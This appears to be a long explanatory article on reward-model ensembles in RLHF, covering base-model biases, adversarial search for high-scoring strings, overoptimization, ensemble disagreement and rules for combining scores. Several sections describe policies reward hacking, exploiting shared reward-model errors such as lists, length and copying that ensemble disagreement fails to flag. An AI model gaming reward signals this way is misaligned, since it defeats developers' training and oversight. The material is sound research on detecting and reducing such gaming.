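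EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts, provided a human comparison. The reward models ranked the same items. Two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time on average, but a reward model and the website's users agreed on only about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The users weren't a representative sample and could see pictures, so the lower agreement with people isn't all due to model error.

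When the question asked for the greatest or best thing, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, although the effect was significant in only half of the models. Answers such as "depends" scored well on both "best" and "worst" questions, so one ranking wasn't simply the reverse of the other. Annotators usually choose the better response, and Christian and colleagues worry that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses.

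They also report that the models overvalue common words. For the "best" question, more frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models. But common words also tend to be more positive, and after the researchers controlled for this, the effect remained in only two models for the "best" question and in eight for the "worst" question. The evidence for overvaluation is therefore good only for the "worst" question, and even there, a common word may be a better answer than an obscure one.

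### The influence of the base model

Developers build a reward model from a language model, called its base model. If the preference data don't determine how to score "love" and "freedom", the base model may determine the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did. The Gemma models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama and Gemma language models themselves differed in the same way, even before they were trained on instructions.

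The researchers then trained new reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between them shrank until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

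This is the most direct evidence that human comparisons don't fully determine a score. The two reward models were trained on the same choices, so their remaining differences on these words came from the base models. More data reduced this influence, which suggests that it comes from gaps in the comparison data and isn't permanent. These results cover only how the models ranked the words, not how far apart the scores were.

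One-token answers are also far from ordinary use, because annotators normally compare whole replies and most tokens are word fragments, code or symbols that no chatbot would give as a complete answer. A strange score for ".assertFalse" therefore has little practical importance. The scores for "love" and "freedom" matter more, because a wide margin between them would imply agreement on a question that people haven't settled.

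### Responses found by search

Nobody can score every response of twenty tokens, so Christian and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm for longer answers. It starts with a string of text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the one-word question, it found "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on each side, which the Gemma model scored at 9.05. The word alone scored 4.56. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that margin of 4.49 amounts to a prediction that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. This is hard to believe, though the researchers didn't test it by asking people.

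When the question had no one-word limit, the search found an answer that scored 9.68 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" When the question asked for the worst thing ever, an answer that scored 7.52 included the sentence "This famous response WINS!" A person would probably prefer a grammatical reply to either. In their later paper, Christian and colleagues treat the longer responses as preliminary evidence that the one-token patterns generalize. The responses are better evidence that the highest scores can go to text that no annotator would have seen.

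A search over tokens is a severe test because it finds strings that an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to write. Choosing the highest-scoring of several thousand sampled answers is a milder test and closer to best-of-n selection.

### A procedure for finding unwarranted confidence

A test for unwarranted confidence has to compare the model's predictions with what people choose. For each pair of responses, the tester records the probability the model gives to the response it scores higher, then asks several people to choose and records the share who choose that response. The model's excess confidence is the average probability minus the average share. If the average probability is 80% and the average share is 62%, the excess is 18 percentage points.

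Start with about 400 familiar pairs that the model hasn't trained on, because some models are overconfident even there. Then run the other tests:

| What to change | Labels to collect | Result that shows unwarranted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use topics and languages missing from the training data | Choices by several people who know the topic or language | Excess confidence is clearly higher than on familiar pairs |
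| Reword or translate both responses | Fresh choices on a sample, to check that the better response is still better | The model reverses its preference but keeps a wide margin |
| Reword one response and compare it with the original | Choices between the two versions | People split about evenly, but the model strongly favours one version |
| Make one response much longer than any in the training data | Choices between the long response and a normal one | The margin keeps growing with length, but people's preference doesn't |
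| Search for the highest-scoring response | Choices between that response and an ordinary good answer | The model predicts near-certainty, but many people choose the ordinary answer |

With 400 pairs in each group, the standard error of each average share is at most 2.5 points. So if excess confidence is more than about 7 points higher than on familiar pairs, the difference is unlikely to be chance. A model can lose accuracy and still pass, as long as its confidence falls too.

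Several people should label each pair, because a single majority label hides how closely people split.

About 30 people are enough for the search test because the predictions are extreme. If 99% of people preferred "LOVE" with asterisks, three or more out of 30 would choose the plain word only about 0.3% of the time.

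## Building an ensemble and interpreting its disagreement

Two reward models can make the same predictions on every training pair and still disagree about a new response. To use an ensemble, developers train several reward models, called members, and score the same responses with each one. They take wide variation in a response's scores as a sign that the training data didn't determine how to score it. This only works if the members differ enough, because an error they all make produces no disagreement.

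### What varies between members

Developers can vary any of the following, listed roughly from the most expensive to the cheapest:

| What varies | How the members come to differ | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Each starts from a separately pretrained language model | The preference labels, and usually the pretraining text |
| Fine-tuning seed | Each gets its own random last layer and order of training examples | The pretrained model and the labels |
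| Data sample | Each trains on a random part of the comparisons | The pretrained model and the annotators |
| Adapter | Each adds its own small set of trainable weights to a frozen model | Most of the network |
| Output head | Each has its own small network that turns features into a score | All the features |
| Dropout mask | Each switches off a random selection of features in one trained model | All the trained weights |

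Anything in the last column can cause a shared error. For example, reward models built on Llama rank words about individual achievement higher than models built on Gemma do, even after training on the same comparisons. Ten members built on Llama would probably agree on how to rank "success" and "friends". A developer would need to add a member built on Gemma to discover that the comparisons hadn't determined that ranking.

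Few developers can afford to pretrain several language models, so most ensembles start from one and lose an important source of variation. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with similar results on familiar data can score a policy's outputs very differently, and that the pretraining seed heavily influences the resulting policies.

Ensembles that take less compute need some way to keep their members from becoming too similar. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so that each member trained on a different half of the data. *RewardUQ* trained 20 output heads on the same features and labels, with a penalty that kept each head's weights close to their random starting values. How much the heads disagree then depends partly on how strong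 the developers make the penalty.

Developers can measure the disagreement more precisely with more members. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation from five members is typically off by about 35%, and one from 20 members by about 16%. Five are enough to compare large groups of inputs, but 20 are better for judging a single response. Adding members of the same kind doesn't remove the errors they share.

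### Putting the scores on a common scale

Each member can add its own constant to every score for a prompt without changing any of its predictions. The raw scores of an ensemble can therefore vary widely when the members agree completely. Suppose three members score the two goldfish poems:

| Member | Poem A | Poem B | Margin | Poem A after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
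| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The variance of poem A's raw scores is 5.5, yet all three members predict that 60% of people prefer it. The members can also disagree about which poem is better when poem A's variance is zero, for example if they all give poem A a 3 but give poem B a 2, a 3 and a 4.

Centring solves this by averaging each member's scores over a fixed set of responses to the prompt, then subtracting that average from each of the member's scores. The last column of the table shows the centred scores, with the two poems as the set. The set must be the same for every member, because changing it moves the zero point.

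*RewardUQ* centres scores during training, with a penalty that pulls the average score of each training pair toward zero. It calls this step crucial and often overlooked, although its tuning chose no penalty for the output heads on three of ten base models. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the constants could drift apart again on unfamiliar ones. Centring the scores after training avoids that risk.

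Gleave and Irving instead measured the variance of the predicted probabilities, from which the constants cancel. This works well for finding pairs where the preferred response is in doubt, but it hides disagreement about the size of wide margins. Members with margins of −1 and 1 predict 27% and 73%, while members with margins of 4 and 6 predict 98.2% and 99.8%, even though the margins differ by 2 in both cases.

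Constants make a large difference in practice. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. For each item in RewardBench, they calculated the variance across models of the accepted response's score, and of the margin between the accepted and rejected responses. Scores were on a scale from 1 to 20.

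| RewardBench category | Median variance of score | Median variance of margin | Mean variance of score | Mean variance of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Chat Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The margins are more informative than the raw scores. If the ten models had made unrelated errors on the two responses, the margins would have had about twice the variance of the scores, or 8 to 11. They had far less, so most of the variation in raw scores came from something that moved both responses' scores together, such as a constant offset that differs between models. Raw scores would also mislead a developer about where the models disagree, because chat has the lowest variance in scores but the highest in margins.

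The tiny variance on Reasoning could mean that the models agreed on clear preferences, or that they all gave narrow margins. It could also mean that all ten had learned the same shortcut of favouring the boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

### What disagreement measures

In the unreviewed preprint *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026), Afrin and Shihab work out how disagreement relates to error. They treat each member's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a constant for that member and prompt, and an error that depends on the response. The ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores.

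Suppose that centring has removed the constants, that each of J members has errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean.

An example with five members and σ² = 1 shows where the formulas come from. The variance of the members' average error is the average of 25 terms, one for each ordered pair of members, including each member paired with itself. Five of the terms are variances of 1, and the other 20 are covariances of ρ. At ρ = 0.8, this gives (5 + 16)/25 = 0.84. Each member's error variance of 1 is the sum of the variance that remains after averaging and the expected disagreement, so the expected disagreement is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.

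| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average score | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

Software that divides by J − 1 instead of J would report a disagreement of 0.20 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.90 at ρ = 0.1.

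If the members' errors stay the same size, disagreement is lowest where the average score is least reliable. A developer who trusted inputs with a disagreement of 0.16 over inputs with 0.72 would be trusting average scores with three times the error variance. Adding members hardly helps when errors are highly correlated. At ρ = 0.8, going from five members to 100 lowers the error variance only from 0.84 to 0.80.

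Disagreement is a better guide if the members' errors grow on unfamiliar inputs but stay equally correlated. With five members and an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, raising each member's error variance σ² from 1 to 4 raises the error variance of the average score from 0.6 to 2.4, and disagreement from 0.4 to 1.6. Developers who use disagreement as a warning rely on this pattern. Whether it holds depends on how correlated the members' errors are on each kind of input.

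### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five members all score an answer 2 points higher when it has headings. Headings might really make the answer 2 points better, or they might make no difference, in which case all five members share an error of 2 points. The members' scores, and therefore their disagreement, are the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this example. If we add an amount to each response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every member's error on that response, with the amounts averaging zero across responses, every score stays the same but the shared errors change. No calculation based only on the members' scores can therefore measure a shared error. Developers need either an assumption about the form of the errors or outside evidence, such as people's choices between answers with and without headings.

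The proof also assumes that each response has a true quality, but advice about necklaces may have no single quality that holds for everyone. Ensemble members trained on the same labels can still give that advice nearly identical scores, so similar scores don't show that people agree about it.

### How selection inflates the score

When a developer picks the response with the highest ensemble score, the choice favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the effect for best-of-n selection. On average, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

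√(2v log n)

where v is the error variance of the average score. This assumes that there are no constants left and that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance.

For five members with error correlation 0.1, the limit is 1.2 points at n = 16 and 2.0 at n = 1,000. With error correlation 0.8, the limits rise to 2.2 and 3.4 points. The selected response can also be worse than the best of the n candidates, on average by up to twice these amounts. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither which response wins nor how much quality the selection loses.

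Inflation can be much smaller than the limit. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, the average inflation never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

The slow growth with n is reassuring only if searching harder doesn't lead to worse kinds of error. The token search that found "LOVE" between asterisks may well break this condition. Reinforcement learning can also break it, because the policy keeps changing, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't extend to such cases.

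### Tests on real models

To measure shared error in real reward models, Afrin and Shihab used a reward model built on Llama as a stand-in for true quality and kept it out of every ensemble. They drew the ensembles from five other models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models each wrote up to 32 candidate responses to each of 200 test prompts.

A four-member ensemble was only as accurate as about 1.5 independent members. Replacing a single DeBERTa model with the ensemble lowered the inflation of the selected score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model's responses and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other's. Quality loss fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The DeBERTa model was also one of the four members, so part of the improvement could come from adding better models.

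The figure of 1.5 probably exaggerates the shared error. If the Llama model scores a response 1 point too high, every member appears to score it 1 point too low, which looks like a shared error. Suppose four members have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the Llama model has errors of the same size. The members' apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the ensemble seems equivalent to 1.6 independent members, close to the 1.5 that Afrin and Shihab measured.

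The paper proves that two stand-ins for quality with independent errors would remove this distortion, but finding such a pair is harder. The rankings from two candidates had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If there is a single quality to measure on the open-ended prompts, at least one of the candidates measured it poorly.

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test because their answers can be checked. Afrin and Shihab formed every possible ensemble from the five models and used each to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Averaging all five models' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, about 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average (95% interval: 0.3 to 5.8 points). About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble picked a wrong answer for most of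 the problems it could have gotten right. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest one or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, didn't clearly beat the plain average.

The small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so there were few correct answers to choose from. Averaging helped a little on one task, but the test is too small to rank the ways of combining scores.

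### Whether disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving had already found that disagreement predicted error only weakly. They trained ensembles on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using small language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Every member started from the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialized last layer, and training adjusted the whole network.

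Gleave and Irving tested the ensemble in active learning, which means choosing the most informative comparisons to label. The program drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparisons where a model's prediction was closest to 50% didn't help either. Gleave and Irving suggest that this second method tends to pick pairs on which people's labels vary a lot, where another noisy label teaches the model little.

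Active learning could also fail because all comparisons are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the disagreement directly:

1. They trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth.
2. They sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on part of the data.
3. For each test pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities.
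4. They calculated the rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions.

The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variance in error. The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated. An ensemble can therefore predict how often people choose each response overall, even if its disagreement doesn't show where it is wrong.

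Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to that model, which also keeps the members alike. The explanation fits the covariance formulas, and the later finding about pretraining seeds supports it. But Gleave and Irving didn't train an ensemble from several pretrained models, so they didn't test it.

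They also speculate that thousands of members might produce adequate estimates, since the correlation rose with ensemble size, but this seems doubtful. A variance estimated from three members is typically off by about 100%, compared with 22% for 42 members, so much of the rise may come from measuring the same disagreement more precisely. Increasing the ensemble from 42 members to thousands would remove little additional noise.

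### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on newer and larger models. Three are ensembles: one of 20 output heads, one of eight adapters and one of 20 dropout masks. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, has a single last layer and calculates how tightly the training pairs determine each of its weights.

The Bayesian method treats a feature's weight as highly uncertain if no training pair differs on that feature, as with the one that is active only for Welsh text. Under one of the study's settings, and ignoring overlap between features, the uncertainty would be 10 points per unit of the Welsh feature. If 100 training pairs had each differed on the feature by one unit, the uncertainty would be 0.1 points per unit.

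The base models were general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion. Skywork had already trained its versions as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. To limit compute, they tried adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

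Each method gives a range for every score. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. This definition works only if the scores are centred. Without centring, two standard deviations either side of the mean would give poem A in the earlier table a range from −1.7 to 7.7, which overlaps almost entirely with poem B's, even though all three members agree on the margin.

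The study's main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 50 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, five of them confidently. Its score is

50/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 5/(20 + 0.2 × 80) = 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46

The penalty partly checks for shared error, because ensemble members that make the same mistake tend to produce confident wrong predictions. But the check relies on the benchmark's labels, so when people are evenly divided over a pair, the result depends on which response the benchmark happens to list as chosen.

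The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the 20 output heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The choice of base model mattered more. Methods that use a frozen model's features did much better with Skywork models than with general ones, where they did worse than adapters and dropout, which involve further training of the language model itself.

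Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. The researchers attribute this to larger models being overconfident. Confident correct predictions rose with size faster than confident wrong ones fell.

These results favour starting from a good reward model, which conflicts with Gleave and Irving's advice to use several pretrained models. A strong shared base gives every member better features, while separate bases make shared errors less likely. An ensemble of reward models from different families could offer some of both benefits, provided the developer centres the scores and checks that the members use a similar scale.

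*RewardUQ* leaves out policy optimization so that the details of policy training don't obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. A method that separates right from wrong predictions on RewardBench's fixed pairs may do less well on responses from a policy trained to score highly.

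## Tracking ensemble disagreement while a policy is optimized

A benchmark tests every reward model on the same fixed responses, but during policy optimization the responses keep shifting toward whatever the reward model scores highly. In experiments, reward models that were equally accurate before optimization diverged in how they scored the new responses, but they also gave high scores to some of the same flaws.

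### The rise and fall of the true reward

Overoptimization begins when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure starts to fall. Finding that point with human judges is expensive, because they would have to assess new responses throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the humans. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, then optimize a policy against the proxy. Because the gold model can score new responses cheaply, they could track the simulated true reward throughout.

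The proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, flattened and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which takes about 150 candidates. With 12,500 candidates, it falls to 0.8.

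Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved and overoptimized the policy less than best-of-n had, so a limit of 10 nats has different effects under the two methods.

Larger policies started better and gained less from optimization. The gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as wide as for smaller policies, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably raise the gold score. In that set-up, the penalty seems to have helped only by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

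RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. The symptoms it lists include verbose, confident-sounding answers and repeated rare tokens that happen to score well.

A gold model is still a reward model, so it gives a single ranking for every pair of responses, even when people would disagree about which is better. A falling gold score shows that the policy has exploited differences between the proxy and the gold model, but the experiment can't represent a question that people haven't settled.

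### Twenty-five models with nearly the same accuracy

Outside such experiments, developers have no gold model, but they can track disagreement within an ensemble. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this reveals. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

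The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding false claims. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on assistant dialogue and 91.3% on factual consistency, with a standard deviation across models of at most 0.8 points.

Each model then picked its favourite from the same set of candidates. This is how often two of the largest models picked the same one:

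| Number of candidates | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Dialogue, different pretraining seeds | Dialogue, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| 32 | 32% | 50% | 35% | 47% |

With 16 candidate responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every model size. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy would not have known how much that choice affected which response was picked.

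Agreeing on the best of 16 responses is harder than agreeing on the better of two, so the drop from 78% to 40% doesn't show that the models diverged further as selection got stronger. The scores are more informative. For summaries, choosing the best of 64 responses instead of a random one raised the selecting model's score by 2.21 points on average. Scores from models with other pretraining seeds rose by 1.68 points, or 76% as much. The share was also 76% with only two candidates. The gap between the two gains grew from 0.15 points with two candidates to 0.53 with 64, in proportion to the selecting model's gain. Selecting on any imperfect measure widens the gap in this way, even if the measure's correlation with the others stays the same.

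Reinforcement learning produces responses that were rare under the starting policy. During training on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one.

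They take this as evidence that the preference labels don't determine the scores of the new responses. That is probably right, but a policy's responses to one prompt also tend to become more alike during training, so they vary less in quality. As with the contested items that Jiang and colleagues studied, this lowers the correlation even if the models' errors are no larger.

### What the ensembles gained

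Eisenstein and colleagues next combined the models into ensembles of five. The members of a pretrain ensemble each have a different pretraining seed, while those of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

With 64 candidate summaries and the largest reward models, summaries selected with a single model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Selecting by an ensemble's mean score raised the win rate to 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble. For dialogue with 32 candidates, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

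The benefit was clearer in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The table gives the judge's average score for dialogue, so the rise and fall is visible as the KL penalty weakens:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
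| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Both ensembles let the policy move further before quality fell, and the pretrain ensemble lost the least quality. But even its score fell with the weakest penalty.

With the largest reward models, the T5 judge recorded little or no decline. Win rates fell as policies moved further from the starting point, however, when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models can overestimate the policy's quality, presumably because it shares some of their errors. The same concern applies to any gold model trained on the proxy's data.

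### Flaws that the ensembles missed

To see what the ensembles were missing, the researchers compared the policies' outputs with the preference data and found five large shifts:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses. After training, they appeared in roughly 50% of the answers from policies trained on three of the ensemble's members, and from the policy trained on the ensemble itself.
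- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original post also doubled. The human labels showed only a slight preference for copying.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out more numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

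Nobody asked people whether they liked the lists, and some may have been improvements. But preferred and rejected responses contained lists equally often, so the labels don't explain such a large change. The summaries are easier to explain, because if every ensemble member learns that slightly longer is slightly better and extrapolates linearly, they will all overrate a very long summary.

Ensemble disagreement can grow during a training run and still miss an error that every member shares. Suppose that in an ensemble of five reward models, headings add 2 points to every member's score, and the phrase "Great question!" adds 3 points to member 1's score but nothing to the other four. Neither improves the answer. A policy trained on member 1 learns to use both, which raises member 1's score by 5 points and the other members' scores by 2. The growing disagreement exposes the problem with the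 phrase but not the problem with the headings, because they raise every score equally.

When the policy is trained on the mean of all five members, headings are still worth 2 points, but the phrase is worth only 0.6. If each change adds 1 point of KL penalty, the policy adopts the headings and leaves out the phrase. The score rises and the members agree perfectly, but the answers are no better. A well-built ensemble can therefore have less disagreement at the end of training partly because its members share the remaining errors.

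Eisenstein and colleagues offer a related explanation, citing earlier work on ensembles. Disagreement indicates uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but it can be too low far from the training data. Optimization pushes the policy away from that boundary.

### Rules for combining the scores

A developer who trains a policy on an ensemble has to combine several scores into one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

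The rules give different results only when members disagree. Suppose all five members give response A a score of 2, but give response B scores of 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. B's scores have a variance of 3.44 (dividing by five) and a standard deviation of 1.85.

| Rule | A | B | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.60 | B |
| Median | 2 | 3.00 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | 0.00 | A |
| Mean − standard deviation | 2 | 0.75 | A |
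| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2 | 0.88 | A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2 | 2.26 | B |

A single member that greatly overrates a response can inflate the ensemble's mean score. Taking the minimum protects against this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but then a single member that underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected. These rules only make sense if the scores are centred, so Eisenstein and colleagues used a centring penalty like the one in *RewardUQ*.

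Hahami and colleagues derived a general formula that contains several of these rules:

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

The formula models an adversary who can give low-scoring members more weight, subject to a KL penalty scaled by β. When β is very large, the adversary changes nothing and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. For response B, the combined score is 2.26 at β = 5, 1.24 at β = 1, and 0.16 at β = 0.1. Response A scores 2 at every β, so the formula prefers B only when β is above about 2.8.

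If a response's possible scores follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with a fixed multiplier. Hahami and colleagues recommend this version for small ensembles, where the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate, but warn that it can be too pessimistic when β is small. At β = 0.1, it gives response B a score of −14.6, although no ensemble member scored B below 0.

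Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty. This saves the developer from tuning another number, but the derivation doesn't require it. With a KL weight of 0.01, the variance multiplier would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning tests. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so it isn't known whether the much larger multiplier would work.

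The formula penalizes disagreement, but changing both minus signs to plus signs would make it reward disagreement instead, and response B would then score 3.81 at β = 1. Hahami and colleagues also derive this version, using a Bayesian argument that doesn't account for the danger of reward hacking.

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. With 64 candidate summaries, the largest pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of comparisons using the mean, 89.5% using the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% using the median, and 88.3% using the minimum. For the smallest models, subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better than using the mean alone, at 73.1% compared with 72.1%. If all five members wrongly give a response 5 points, every rule in the table returns 5.

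### A more favourable result

Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, reporting that cautious rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection. They followed Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, mostly of 44 million parameters. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score didn't fall with either the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the training labels contained errors. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they contained errors.

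In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

With clean labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores almost tripled during training when the policy was optimizing their mean. With label errors, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. Under the variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Since the gold scores also improved, the penalty evidently steered the policy away from responses that individual members scored too highly.

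But this makes the variance a poor warning sign in such a run. Training directly pushes the policy to keep the variance low, which it can do by moving toward errors that all members share. A reward model not used in the training score is a better check.

Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the dataset to imitate disagreement between annotators, who agree only about 60% to 75% of the time. They chose the errors at random, so errors were no more common on questions that divide people. Every pair has a 75% chance of carrying the gold model's label, and the best margin is 1.10 whether the pair is easy or hard. Real annotators might split 95:5 on an arithmetic question and 50:50 on the goldfish poems. The experiment therefore tests careless labelling when the right answer is known, and its results don't carry over to contested comparisons.

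This may also help explain why the two studies disagree. Coste and colleagues trained and evaluated their models with labels from one gold model, so any feature that both the proxies and the gold model scored highly, such as lists, would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and examined the outputs directly.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Running five reward models at every training step is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead estimated uncertainty from the last layer of a single model, much as the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* does. Their estimate is

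b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where e is the response's list of features, M summarizes the features of all the training responses, and b is a constant. With a single feature that equals 1 in 100 training responses, M is about 100. A new response with a value of 1 then has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with a value of 5 has 0.5b. Unlike disagreement between members, this number must grow as a feature moves beyond its usual range.

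Tests of the method used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, on assistant dialogue and Reddit summaries. The estimated uncertainty rose on both tasks as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on the summaries, and using five models didn't help.

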